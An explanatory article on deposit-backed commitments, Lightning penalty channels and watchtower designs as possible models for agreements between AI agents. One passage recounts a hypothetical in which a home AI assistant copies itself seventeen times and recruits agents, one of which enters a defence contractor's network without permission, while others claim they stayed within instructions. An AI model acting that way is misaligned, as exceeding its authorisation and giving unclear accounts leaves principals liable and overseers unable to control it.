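# Penalty-enforced commitments and watchtowers as models for agreements between AI agents

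## What makes a promise credible, and what a penalty needs in order to work

A penalty-enforced commitment is a promise whose maker deposits money in advance and forfeits it if someone shows a breach. Tenants and building contractors post such deposits, and a court can settle disputes over who keeps the money. Over the past decade, designers of blockchain payment systems have built versions that work between strangers without a court. Many of these designs depend on someone noticing the breach in time. A watchtower is a third party that watches for breaches on behalf of someone who may be offline.

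People who study AI agents have taken an interest in such schemes. The term "AI agent" now usually means a large language model running in a software loop, in which it plans a step, uses tools to carry it out, observes the result and repeats. Agents have begun to do business for their principals, the people and organisations on whose behalf they act. In January 2026, for instance, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders at two banks authorise an agent to complete purchases, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). When agents deal with each other, much of what they exchange is promises, such as to pay on delivery, to keep data private or to hold a price until Friday. Game theorists were studying whether such promises should be believed long before AI agents existed.

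### A promise that changes nothing

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the one-shot version, they play only once. Each cell in the table below lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
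| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any four figures with the same ranking would work. Ordinary trade can have this structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each does best by keeping their own cap and also getting the other's.

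A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A's best response is to defect whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

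Now let A announce beforehand that it will cooperate. The announcement costs nothing and alters no number in the table. If B believes it, B's best response is to defect and collect 5. A still earns more by defecting too, whatever it has said, and B can work that out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of the field, puts the failure down to commitment: both players already know everything about the game, so no improvement in understanding or communication would help. (Recent language models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas too, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found.)

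A promise would help if A could not escape it and it depended on what B does. If A is bound to cooperate when B cooperates and to defect when B defects, B gets a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so B cooperates. Binding A to cooperate no matter what would be useless, because B would defect and get 5.

### Four ways to back a promise

A commitment differs from a bare promise in that something makes breaking it either impossible or harmful to the player who breaks it. Four main mechanisms can do this. The first is repeated dealing or reputation, where a player who breaks a promise today loses future business. With the payoffs above, this can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is at least one half and a cheated partner never cooperates again. The second is a penalty, which takes money or something else of value from the player who breaks the promise. The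 third is removing the option to break it, as a commander does by burning an invading army's boats so that it cannot retreat. The fourth is showing one's decision procedure, so that the other side can check in advance how one will act. This is the idea behind program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game between programs that can read one another's code.

All four have known weaknesses. Reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players, and legal contracts are incomplete and expensive to enforce, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes. Revealing its decision procedure is hard for a system that nobody can interpret. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, suggests that advanced AI systems may turn out as messy and opaque as human brains, and that humans, who share an evolutionary history, could even be better at credible honesty than independently trained AI systems.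 Whatever makes promises believable also makes threats believable, as Leskelä points out, so a better commitment device won't necessarily benefit everyone involved.

A penalty works by changing the payoffs in the table. Suppose each player hands over a deposit, which a neutral party destroys if that player defects. A deposit of 4 reduces the payoff for cheating a cooperator from 5 to 1, and the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −3. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The deposit must exceed 2 for this to work, because cheating a cooperator pays 5 and cooperating with one pays 3.

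A deposit of 1.5 is too small to secure mutual cooperation. A player facing a cooperator still does better by defecting (3.5 rather than 3), but a player facing a defector now does better by cooperating (0 rather than −0.5). The stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one player cooperates and the other exploits it.

### Why courts reach AI agents poorly

When a person or company seriously breaches an agreement, the penalty usually comes from a court or the threat of one. An AI agent has no legal personality of its own, so nobody can sue it or make it testify. Xu (2026) concludes in *The Agent Economy* that the only meaningful consequence an agent faces for breaching a contract is that someone may switch it off.

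Xu argues for an economy in which agents hold their own money on blockchains, and the paper overstates the gap in the law. The people behind an agent may well be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites a suit filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in which California alleges that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

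Liability of this kind requires a person who can be held liable, and finding that person can be difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, others report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The technology needed for such a case is available and inexpensive. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or close to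 ninety agents per person.

Even an identifiable principal may live in another jurisdiction or lack the money to pay a judgment, and even a careful one could not have foreseen some breaches. Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They think this falls short, and compare it to a legal system that could punish an employer for a violent employee but never the employee. The employer cannot watch everything, but the employee can prevent the harm by not doing it.

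Courts may also be too slow to enforce agreements between AI agents. Two agents can close a deal before a human reviewer has looked at it, and the seller may have shipped the goods by the time anyone objects. Blycha and colleagues describe courts as responding slowly and after the event. A lawsuit also seems unlikely when a contract is worth a fraction of a cent. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, consider regulation in general too slow for settings that mix people and algorithms. Most of them work for blockchain organisations and have an obvious interest in the alternative, and neither paper measures the delay.

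One response is to change the law. Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties every agent to a legal person, with software that checks each act against the applicable rules as it happens. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI systems, which could own property and be sued in its own name. They expect that too few people would adopt it voluntarily. The A-corp is meant to deter misconduct in the same way as a deposit, by putting property at risk, but a deposit doesn't require new legislation. A deposit also works better than reputation when agents can change their names, since an agent can escape a bad record by taking a new identity, but doing so doesn't release the money it locked up.

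### The blockchain vocabulary

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep copies of and no single owner controls. The computers add new entries in batches, called blocks, under rules that make old entries very expensive to rewrite.

People and programs use digital signatures to act on a blockchain. A digital signature is a mark on a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify. Anyone can make a new key without permission or identity papers, which is convenient for an agent and also makes new identities nearly free.

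A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, so the hash can identify the file without containing it.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when conditions in its code are met. Collateral, or a bond, is money that someone locks up in advance and loses if another party shows that they broke the agreement. Taking this money is called slashing. A timelock stops anyone from spending certain money until a set time, or a set number of blocks, has passed.

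Xu describes the smart contract as an agreement, an escrow agent and a court in one. The comparison with a court is too generous, because a smart contract can act only on evidence its code can check. It cannot hear witnesses or ask what the parties meant, as a judge can.

Suppose agent A sells agent B an exclusive licence to a dataset. A signs the licence, which identifies the dataset by its hash. A smart contract holds A's collateral, and a timelock keeps A from withdrawing it for 1,000 blocks. If anyone shows the contract two licences signed by A for the same hash but different buyers, the contract slashes the collateral. B doesn't need to know who A is or where A's principal lives.

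### Six conditions

Whether B should rely on A's promise of exclusivity depends on six things, and they apply to any promise that rests on a penalty.

1. Someone can prove the breach.
2. The loss outweighs the gain.
3. Someone is looking.
4. The answer arrives in time.
5. Nobody has bought the watcher or the enforcer.
6. The agent's choices respond to the loss.

Proof is easy in the example because A's own signatures provide it. If A had secretly passed the data to a second buyer without a licence, or sold B a dataset full of errors, the contract would have nothing to compare.

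Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on both its size and the chance of suffering it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a deposit of 4 is ample if every breach is penalized. If only one breach in four is penalized, the expected loss is 1, so cheating a cooperator yields 4 on average, which is still more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Rare, very large gains are a particular problem for a deposit of fixed size. Sun and colleagues warn that systems that rely on monitoring and penalties fall short where such gains exist, and mention losses of $20 million from incidents in which someone exploited lopsided payoffs.

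For a penalty to work, someone must also detect the breach in time. Neither B's licence nor the second buyer's shows anything wrong by itself, so someone must compare the two. They must then use the proof before the timelock runs out, because after block 1,000 A can take the collateral back and the proof has no effect. An agent that is offline during those blocks needs someone else to do this for it.

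Whoever would submit the proof that A cheated can be bribed. Any payment for silence smaller than the collateral leaves A better off than a slashing would. A could also pay the operators who assemble the blocks to leave the proof out. Sun and colleagues describe a similar weakness in schemes where a trusted go-between vouches for what an agent's software really is. The go-between can take a bribe to misreport without risk if no single agent can show that the go-between cheated.

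Human contracts mostly take the last condition for granted, because people dislike losing money. An agent's collateral may belong to its principal, and if nothing in the agent's training or instructions gives that money any weight, the threat of losing it will not change what the agent does, at least until the principal steps in. The penalty also has to fall on the agent that made the choice, not on a copy or a bystander with other goals. Arbel and colleagues assume that competent agents will refrain from harmful acts when the sanction, on balance, sets back their goals, and experiments can test this prediction.

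## How a payment channel punishes the use of a revoked state

In a payment channel, two parties make a joint deposit on a blockchain and keep changing how they divide it by sending each other signed messages. Only the opening and closing of the channel go on the blockchain. People build channels because blockchains are slow. Bitcoin handles about 7 transactions a second, while Poon and Dryja's *The Bitcoin Lightning Network* puts Visa's holiday peak at around 45,000. Their 2015 design became the Lightning Network, a web of channels that also carries payments between people who share no channel.

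A channel works like a contract that the parties amend with every payment. Each amendment leaves behind an older version that both parties signed and that the blockchain would accept as readily as the latest one. Each party therefore has to promise never to use an old version, even one that was more favourable to it. A version that both have agreed to give up is called a revoked state, and Lightning penalises a party that uses one.

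### Two versions of the same agreement

Suppose Alice contributes 7 and Bob 3 to open a channel with a deposit of 10. Moving the deposit requires both their signatures. If Bob vanished after Alice had paid in, her 7 would be stuck, so before funding the deposit they sign a transaction that gives each of them their money back.

The transaction that divides the deposit is called a commitment transaction, and it has two versions. Bob signs one and gives it to Alice, who can add her own signature and publish it whenever she likes. Alice signs the other and gives it to Bob, who can do the same. Both versions spend the same deposit, so only one can go through, and both give Alice 7 and Bob 3. Whoever publishes has to wait for their own share. If Alice publishes her version, Bob receives his 3 at once, but her 7 stays locked for an agreed delay (40 days in Poon and Dryja's example).

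Because Alice and Bob hold mirrored versions, the one that is published identifies who is responsible. Alice never gives Bob her signature on her own version, so if that version appears on the blockchain, either she published it or someone else has her keys. The delay then gives Bob time to contest it.

Alice can take the locked money in her version when the delay is over, but Bob can take it immediately if he knows a secret that Alice generated for that version alone. When they sign, Alice gives Bob only the hash of the secret, which is enough for the blockchain to verify the secret later. (In the 2015 draft, the parties handed over private keys instead.) Bob's claim also needs his signature, because otherwise Alice could use her own secret to skip the delay.

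### Changing the balance

Alice now buys something from Bob for 3, so the new division is 4 for her and 6 for him. In Poon and Dryja's scheme, the update runs in this order:

1. Bob signs a new version for Alice, in which she holds 4. She can now publish either state and would prefer the old one, so Bob doesn't yet treat himself as paid.
2. Alice signs a new version for Bob, in which he holds 6, and gives him the secret for her old version.
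3. Bob gives Alice the secret for his old version.

Alice has now revoked the state in which she held 7. She may still have the file, and the blockchain would still accept it, but Bob can take her share if she publishes it.

The order protects both Alice and Bob. If Alice signed Bob's new version but held back her secret, she could publish the old state while he published the new one, and whichever reached the blockchain first would decide whether she had paid. The general rule in *OTS-PC* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025), given for its own channel design, is that the party whose claim shrinks must commit to the new state before the other party can use it. That party is normally the payer, but it is the receiver when a payment travelling through several channels fails and returns to its sender. Lerner and Futoransky warn that software in which the payer always commits first would bring the race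 back.

### What Bob can do about a breach

Suppose Alice publishes the old version anyway. Bob receives 3 at once and the other 7 stays locked. If he notices before the delay ends, he presents the secret, signs, and takes the 7 as well. He ends up with all 10 and Alice with nothing, although an honest closing would have left her with 4. If he doesn't notice in time, Alice collects the 7 and Bob permanently loses 3. He can hire a watchtower to watch for old versions on his behalf.

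Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues (2026), in *LeanDY*, proved that this mechanism works, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their model allows any number of updates, whereas earlier verifications of Lightning had either stopped at a fixed bound or simplified the protocol. According to their theorem, the penalty reaches the blockchain if

*Bob's response time + confirmation time < the delay on Alice's share.*

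With a delay of 100 blocks, for instance, Bob could take 60 blocks to respond and the network 39 to confirm his transaction.

The theorem assumes that Bob responds, that nobody has stolen a key, and that the miners, who run the computers that assemble Bitcoin's blocks, include valid transactions. Security tools of this kind usually model an attacker who controls the whole network and can block a message forever. Such an attacker could prevent any penalty, so Jeanteur and colleagues had to add timing assumptions by hand. Of the six conditions for a working penalty, their proof supports the one about proving a breach. It assumes that someone is watching and that the network includes the response in time. The model also leaves out transaction fees, which matter in practice.

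### How likely detection must be

Call the probability that Bob catches a breach *p*. If she publishes the old state, she gets 7 when he misses it and nothing when he catches it, so she can expect (1 − *p*) × 7. Closing honestly gives her 4. She is better off honest when

(1 − *p*) × 7 < 4,

which means that *p* must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. In general, if her current balance is *c* and her balance in the revoked state was *b*, the penalty deters her when

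*p* > 1 − *c*/*b*.

Alice risks the 4 that belongs to her to win 3 that belongs to Bob, so her collateral is her current balance. People often describe the Lightning penalty as losing everything in the channel, which is true, but most of those funds may already belong to the victim.

This is an unusual bond because it shrinks as Alice pays Bob. With 2 left in the channel, she is deterred only if the chance of detection exceeds 71%. With 1 left, the figure is 86%. With nothing left, it is 100%, because she has nothing to lose and any chance that Bob isn't watching makes the attempt worthwhile. Alice can also choose which revoked state to publish, so *b* is the highest balance she has ever held. In a channel where money often flows back and forth, that could be nearly the whole deposit.

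The calculation leaves out fees and any future business with Bob that Alice would lose. It also assumes she is indifferent to risk, which fits an attacker who opens thousands of channels and cares only about the average payoff.

### The channel reserve

To prevent empty balances, Lightning requires each party to leave a minimum amount in the channel, called the channel reserve. The specification recommends 1% of the deposit, as David Harding's *Disclosure* (2024) explains. With that reserve, Alice cannot spend her balance below 0.1 in a channel of 10.

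The reserve helps only a little. Bob has to keep 0.1 too, so the most an old state could give Alice is 9.9. In the worst case, the required chance of detection is therefore 1 − 0.1/9.9, or about 99%. A 10% reserve would lower it to 89%. To lower it to 50%, each party would have to keep a third of the deposit in reserve, and that money couldn't be used for payments.

Harding also considers the reserve weak security against vandals, who might gladly give up 1% of a channel to make someone else lose 98%. He was writing about a flaw he had found in how channels handle fees. A commitment transaction pays a fee to whichever miner includes it, and the miner keeps that fee even if the state has been revoked. Older versions of all four major Lightning programs accepted states with such high fees that a cheater working with a miner could have taken up to 98% of a channel's money. Even if Bob had proved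 the breach and answered in time, he would have lost most of his money, because it had gone to a miner outside the agreement.

Before Harding published the flaw in December 2024, the developers limited the share of a channel's funds that can go to fees. Some theft is still possible, but the amount is bounded, according to the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech (2024). A complete fix depends on changes to how Bitcoin's computers pass transactions to one another. The Lean proof could not have revealed the flaw because its model does not include fees.

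### Breaches by accident

To take Alice's money, Bob has to present a signature and a secret. Nothing in the script asks why she published the old state.

Suppose Alice's phone breaks and she restores last week's backup. Her software may treat last week's state as current and publish it when she closes the channel. Bob can then take all her money in the channel, even if the old state gave her less than she holds today. Lightning developers call these old states "toxic waste". Bitcoin Optech's *LN-Penalty* points out that this danger conflicts with the general aim of making software as easy as possible to back up and restore. An AI agent would face the same danger if its operator restored it from a saved copy after a crash.

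Bitcoin Optech also lists as a limitation that the penalty is always 100% of the publisher's balance. This is harsh on someone who makes a mistake while holding a large balance, but it takes little from a fraudster who has already spent nearly everything.

One remedy would be to charge a fixed fine and divide the rest of the money according to the latest state, but Alice would have to sign a separate penalty transaction for every pair of an old state and a newer one, or 499,500 transactions for a channel with 1,000 states. In *Lightning Channels With Tunable Penalties* (2022), a developer posting as jlspc avoids this by keeping the fine apart from the balance. Each party puts up a small extra deposit, slightly larger than the agreed fine. To close the channel alone, Alice must first publish a numbered notice that uses this deposit, and then wait. If the notice is for a revoked state, Bob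 takes the fine, which also stops Alice from going any further. He can then close the channel at the correct balance, so Alice keeps her 4 and loses only the fine.

The scheme requires no change to Bitcoin. A fine of size *F* deters Alice when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × (*b* − *c*).

If Bob catches nine breaches in ten, a fine of just over 0.33 is enough to deter Alice from trying to take the 3 in the example. The fine doesn't shrink with Alice's balance. Even if she had nothing left in the channel and could publish an old state worth 7, a fine of about 0.8 would deter her. Under the ordinary penalty, a 90% chance of detection would not.

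jlspc considers the protocol unsuitable for casual users because it can require them to act at a particular time, weeks or months after a payment has expired. The protocol also can't distinguish error from fraud any better than Lightning can, but it lets the parties decide in advance how much an error should cost.

### Replacing a state without a penalty

Some channels need no penalty because nobody wants to use an old state. *eltoo* (Decker, Russell and Osuntokun, 2018) describes an early example in which Alice only ever pays Bob. Each new state gives Bob more than the last, and only he can complete and publish one, so he publishes the latest. This would suit a customer who buys data by the page. It stops working once Bob needs to send money back, because he would then prefer an older state.

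Another approach is to number the states and use the one with the highest number. Bitcoin's original software had numbers for this purpose, but nothing forced miners to respect them, so a party could pay a miner to confirm an old version. Blockchains with more capable smart contracts can enforce the rule directly in a state channel. A contract holds the deposit, and either party can submit a signed state. The other party then has a dispute window in which to submit one with a higher number. When the window closes, the contract carries out the highest-numbered state it has received. A state can be a division of money, the position in a game, or the terms of a deal.

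Eltoo is a design for bringing this rule to Bitcoin. If Alice publishes state 50 when the latest is state 100, a waiting period begins, and Bob can publish state 100 to replace hers. Alice can't then go back to state 50, because only a state with a higher number can replace the current one. If the waiting period ends without a newer state, the division is final. Alice receives the 4 she was entitled to and loses the fee she paid for the failed attempt.

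Eltoo's numbered states remove many of Lightning's drawbacks. If Alice publishes an old state by accident, she loses only a fee, provided that Bob responds with the newer one. Both parties store the same information and need only the latest version of it. Numbered states also make it easier for a channel to have more than two members. Under a penalty scheme, if Alice publishes an old state that gives her money now belonging partly to Bob and partly to Carol, each of them must be able to recover their own share without being able to seize the other's. In eltoo, any member can publish the newest state instead. Bitcoin's limits on script size capped an eltoo channel at 7 or 150 members, depending on the transaction format, but Decker and colleagues expected more compact signatures to remove the cap.

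Most of the deterrent disappears. If a breach gains *G* when it succeeds and loses *L* when someone catches it, it loses money on average only when *p*, the probability of being caught, exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the table below, Alice has a revoked state worth 7, and the lost fee in eltoo is set at 0.001 for illustration.

| Design | What Alice loses if Bob catches her | Detection needed when she holds 4 | Detection needed when she holds 0.1 |
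|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning penalty | Her current balance | 43% | 98.6% |
| Fixed fine of 1 | 1 | 75% | 87% |
| Eltoo | A fee of 0.001 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The Lightning penalty is the strongest of these when Alice still has a lot in the channel, and a fixed fine is better once she has little. Eltoo protects Bob completely if he always answers in time, since cheating then gains nothing. But if he is sometimes offline, Alice has little reason not to try cheating whenever she closes a channel. The threat of the Lightning penalty gives Bob some protection even when nobody is watching.

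Eltoo also needs Bitcoin to change. A Bitcoin signature is normally tied to the exact earlier transaction whose money is being spent. Eltoo relies on a new signature option that removes this tie, so that the latest state can attach to any earlier one. Decker and colleagues call the option SIGHASH_NOINPUT and considered the change minimal. In December 2024, more than six years after the proposal, Harding wrote that every Lightning deployment still used the penalty. Bitcoin Optech lists eltoo, under its newer name LN-Symmetry, as a proposal and describes the penalty design as the only fully developed one.

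### A counter combined with a penalty

Lerner and Futoransky combine numbered states with a full penalty, using features that Bitcoin already has. Their channels rely on one-time signatures, which come from a key meant to sign a single message. To close a channel alone, Alice has to sign the number of the state she is using. If she signs 50 when the latest state is 100, Bob can publish a penalty transaction that they both signed when they agreed on state 100. The transaction pays Bob the whole deposit after its script checks that the number Alice signed is lower than 100.

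One penalty transaction therefore covers every earlier state, so Bob and his watchtower need to store only the latest one. In Lightning, the data a watchtower must keep grows with the number of updates. This penalty is still as severe as Lightning's, so a restored backup is just as dangerous and the required chance of detection is the same.

The newer design saves storage but needs a longer safety margin to forward payments, because it proves a breach differently. In Lightning, the secret alone proves a breach. In the newer design, Bob has to show both the number that Alice signed and a transaction proving that they later agreed on something else, so payments passing through the channel to other people can't be settled until the dispute is over. Lerner and Futoransky estimate that a channel would need a safety margin of 115 blocks, or about 19 hours, to forward such payments, compared with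 34 to 40 blocks in conventional Lightning channels.

They also object to Lightning's rule that only the party who closes the channel has to wait. When Alice closes alone, she pays the fees and her money stays locked, while Bob gets his share immediately. Each would therefore rather go silent and let the other close. If waiting and fees together cost more than a cooperative closing, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. In their design, both parties wait, no matter who closes. Bob can still delay Alice by refusing to answer, and they think no system based on proving fraud after the fact can prevent this.

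### How often anyone pays the penalty

Penalty transactions leave a trace on the blockchain, so researchers can look for them. The research arm of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, found 241 possible cases between November 2017 and June 2019, worth 2.22 bitcoin in total. The Block's *Lightning Network nodes have claimed $24,000 in 'justice transactions'* puts the average at about $100 per case. BitMEX warned that some of the 241 may have been false positives or users testing the system.

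According to The Cryptonomist, BitMEX found in January 2020 that penalties made up 0.30% of the channel closures made by one party alone. BitMEX Research's *Lightning Network (Part 7)* (2020) reports 60,735 such closures by 23 January, which would mean roughly 180 penalties. BitMEX had counted more penalties than that seven months earlier, so either the method had changed or much of the first count was wrong.

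The most recent figure is much lower. *Lightning Network 2025 Stats*, a review that uses data from the analytics site Amboss, reports seven penalty closures in 2025, when the amount of bitcoin in Lightning channels reached a record.

Seven penalties is what one would expect if the threat deters cheating, but it is weak evidence of deterrence. The count leaves out any breach that nobody caught, and it may include people who restored an old backup and did not mean to cheat. A count based on public lists would also miss private channels, which accounted for 28% of the one-sided closures in BitMEX Research's data. No one has run a comparable network without a penalty to find out how many people would cheat.

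## Watchtowers: hiring someone to look for a breach

Bob can punish Alice for using a revoked state only if he notices in time. Lightning channels usually give him 144 blocks, or about 24 hours, to respond, according to Leinweber, Grundmann and colleagues in *TEE-Based Distributed Watchtowers for Fraud Protection in the Lightning Network*. A broken laptop or a long power cut could make him miss the deadline.

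The *Watchtowers* page in the manual for Core Lightning, one of the main Lightning programs, explains that a hired watchtower can publish the penalty for Bob while he is offline. If Bob alone would catch half of all breaches and a tower would independently catch 90%, the chance that at least one of them catches Alice is 95%. That would deter her from publishing an old state worth 7 even if she had only 1 left in the channel, because deterrence would then require an 86% chance of catching her.

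### What a watchtower can and cannot do

Each time Alice revokes a state, Bob prepares and signs a penalty transaction that would take her money, then encrypts it and sends it to the tower. The tower checks each new block for revoked states and publishes the matching penalty transaction if it finds one.

Bob's signature fixes where the money goes, so the tower can't redirect it. The tower has none of Bob's keys, so it can't close the channel or make payments from it. It also can't penalise Alice for closing honestly, because Bob has no secret for the latest state and can't prepare a penalty without one. The main danger is that the tower does nothing when Alice cheats.

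The blockchain, not the watchtower, decides who is right by checking the secret and the signatures. In *BRICK*, Avarikioti, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2019) compare the blockchain to a judge. A mediator would be involved before any money moved, like the committee in *BRICK*, which has to approve a closing that only one party wants. An auditor examines the records afterwards. In a variant of *BRICK* for regulated currencies, a tax authority can ask to see a channel's history but must first post the request on the blockchain. An audit can still be useful a year later, whereas a watchtower that responds one block after the deadline may be too late to recover anything.

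### Recognising a breach without seeing the balances

A watchtower that could read every penalty transaction would learn a lot about its clients' finances. Lightning prevents this by encrypting each penalty transaction with the corresponding old state as the key.

Every Bitcoin transaction has an identifier, a 32-byte hash of its contents. Bob knows what Alice's old commitment transaction contains, because he signed it, so he can calculate its identifier even though nobody has published it. The procedure in *Watchtower protocol specification (BOLT DRAFT REV.1)*, a draft standard for Lightning towers, is as follows:

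1. Bob encrypts the penalty transaction with a key made from the full identifier of the old state.
2. He sends the tower the encrypted transaction and the first half of the identifier, called the locator.
3. The tower compares the locators on its list with the identifiers of all transactions in each new block.
4. If one matches, the published transaction gives the tower the missing half. The tower makes the key, decrypts the penalty transaction and publishes it.

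The missing half is 16 bytes long, far too long to guess, so the tower can't read what it is storing until Alice cheats. Lightning Labs' *Watchtowers*, the documentation for another major Lightning program, notes that the tower still learns how often the channel changes.

The encryption also stops the tower from checking whether a file contains a working penalty transaction, as McCorry, Bakshi and colleagues point out in *Pisa*. The draft standard lets the tower reject files of an impossible size, but Bob could still send meaningless data of the right length.

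### How much a watchtower has to store

Thaddeus Dryja, who co-designed Lightning, proposed this kind of tower in 2016 under the name Monitor. The storage it needs grows in proportion to the number of updates, because each penalty transaction works against only one old state. Dryja estimated that 10,000 channels with a million payments each would require about 1 terabyte, or 100 megabytes per channel and 100 bytes per payment.

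Bob could save the tower most of this space by sending it his secrets instead of finished transactions, because Lightning generates the secrets so that all the old ones can be recalculated from 49 stored values. But a tower that held everything needed to build a penalty could direct the penalty payment to itself. Sending finished transactions makes the tower's storage grow linearly, but it means Bob doesn't have to trust the tower with his money.

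*Garrison* (Mirzaei, Sakzad and colleagues) reduces the tower's storage by making the cheater publish most of the penalty. To collect money from any state in a Garrison channel, Alice has to publish an extra transaction that contains both parties' signatures on the penalty for that state. The tower copies the signatures from the blockchain. The penalty also needs a secret from each party, and they exchange these secrets only after they have replaced the state, so Bob can't use the signatures to punish an honest closing. The tower's storage grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from a thousand updates to a million roughly doubles it.

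| Design | Tower's storage per channel | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Proportional to the number of updates (about 100 MB for a million) | Lightning as it is |
| Garrison | Proportional to the logarithm of the number of updates | A new type of channel, but no change to Bitcoin |
| TEE Guard | Constant, about 2 kB | Lightning as it is, and towers with special processors |
| Pisa | Constant, about 162 bytes | A blockchain with more capable smart contracts, such as Ethereum |

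TEE Guard, designed by Leinweber and colleagues, gives the tower Bob's secrets but keeps them in a sealed part of the processor that the tower's owner cannot read. Pisa needs so little space because it works with state channels, where the highest-numbered state wins, so the tower only has to keep the latest one. McCorry and colleagues admit that tracking many different watching periods could take more space.

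### Pisa: a signed receipt and a deposit

In Monitor, a client whose watchtower does nothing has no evidence that the tower took the job. Under Pisa, the tower gives the client a signed receipt and loses a deposit if the client can use that receipt to prove that the tower failed.

1. **Deposit.** The tower sets up a smart contract and locks a large deposit in it. To get the money back, it must announce that it is leaving and then wait. The wait has to outlast every receipt it has issued.
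2. **Appointment.** Bob sends the tower a hash of the latest state, the state's number, both parties' signatures and the period he wants covered. For a channel with two members, this comes to about 162 bytes. The tower checks the signatures and makes sure that the channel's dispute window is long enough for it to respond.
3. **Receipt.** The tower signs a receipt that names the channel, the state's number and the start and end of the period. The receipt also contains the hash of a secret, and it isn't valid until the tower reveals the secret.
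4. **Payment.** Bob sends a small payment that the tower can collect only by revealing the secret, so taking the fee makes the receipt valid. If the tower never collects, Bob can recover his money.
5. **Response.** If Alice submits an old state while Bob is away, the tower submits the hash with the higher number, and the contract rejects hers.
6. **Recourse.** If the tower fails to respond, the channel's contract records when the dispute began and ended and which state it settled on. When Bob returns, he submits his receipt and the secret to the tower's contract. The contract checks that the dispute fell within the period and that the receipt's number is at least as high as that of the settled state. If so, the tower forfeits the deposit.

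Bob repeats the appointment, receipt and payment each time the channel changes. He pays through a one-way payment channel with the tower, so these steps normally cost nothing on the blockchain.

McCorry and colleagues tested the contracts on a private Ethereum network. At May 2018 prices, setting up the tower's contract cost $2.53, submitting a newer state cost 14 cents and proving a failure cost 8 cents. The tests show that the process is affordable, but they did not measure whether a tower would behave honestly with real money at stake.

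The design also protects the tower. The tower sees valid signatures before it accepts the job, so Bob can't give it useless data and then blame it for failing. If the tower fails, the contract destroys its deposit rather than using it to compensate Bob, because a tower that expected to lose its money could otherwise set up a fake client, fail that client on purpose and pay the compensation to itself.

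### One deposit behind many promises

Avarikioti, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues object that Pisa's deposit is not tied to any particular channel or client, so a tower can pledge the same money many times.

Suppose a tower has a deposit of 100 and agrees to watch five channels, each worth 60. Every client sees a deposit larger than their channel. If the tower ignores a breach in one channel, it loses 100, while the cheater gains at most 60, which isn't enough to cover the tower's loss. But if it ignores breaches in two channels at once, the cheaters can gain 120 and the tower still loses only 100. If it ignores breaches in all five, the cheaters can gain up to 300, and the tower loses the same 100.

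| Channels in which the tower ignores a breach | Most the cheaters can gain | What the tower loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 5 | 300 | 100 |

To cover the worst case, the deposit would have to be at least 300. The actual deposit, split evenly among the five clients, covers 20 each, or a third of each channel's value. Once one client proves that the watchtower failed, no deposit remains to back the other four clients' receipts.

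The privacy that conceals clients' business also prevents them from easily finding out how much the tower has promised. McCorry and colleagues acknowledge that a tower's possible gain from cheating is hard to measure, because an appointment becomes public only if there is a dispute or a client seeks recourse. They describe an extension that reserves part of the deposit for each client, with lower fees for clients who accept less cover. The extension could also use the reserved money to compensate clients, but that would bring back the problem of fake clients.

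*Thunderdome* (2025), a design in which groups of watchers guard a channel, applies the stricter rule that the deposits watchers can lose after a fraud must total at least the channel's balance.

### Cerberus: one deposit for one channel

In Cerberus channels, an extension of Lightning, the tower puts down a separate deposit for each channel. Avarikioti, one of the designers, sets out the transactions in *Payment Channels Designing Secure Watchtowers*. Bob and the tower must both sign any transaction that moves the deposit, and they sign the permitted ones in advance.

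If Alice publishes a revoked state, the tower can immediately publish a transaction that sends both her share and Bob's to Bob. If the tower hasn't done so when the delay ends, Bob can publish another transaction to claim his own share and the tower's deposit.

Bitcoin's scripts cannot look up a record of past disputes the way Pisa's contract does. In Cerberus, the transaction that penalises the tower must instead spend Bob's share of the old state. That share is on the blockchain only if Alice has published the old state, and it remains unspent only if the tower has failed to act, so a tower that responds in time cannot be penalised.

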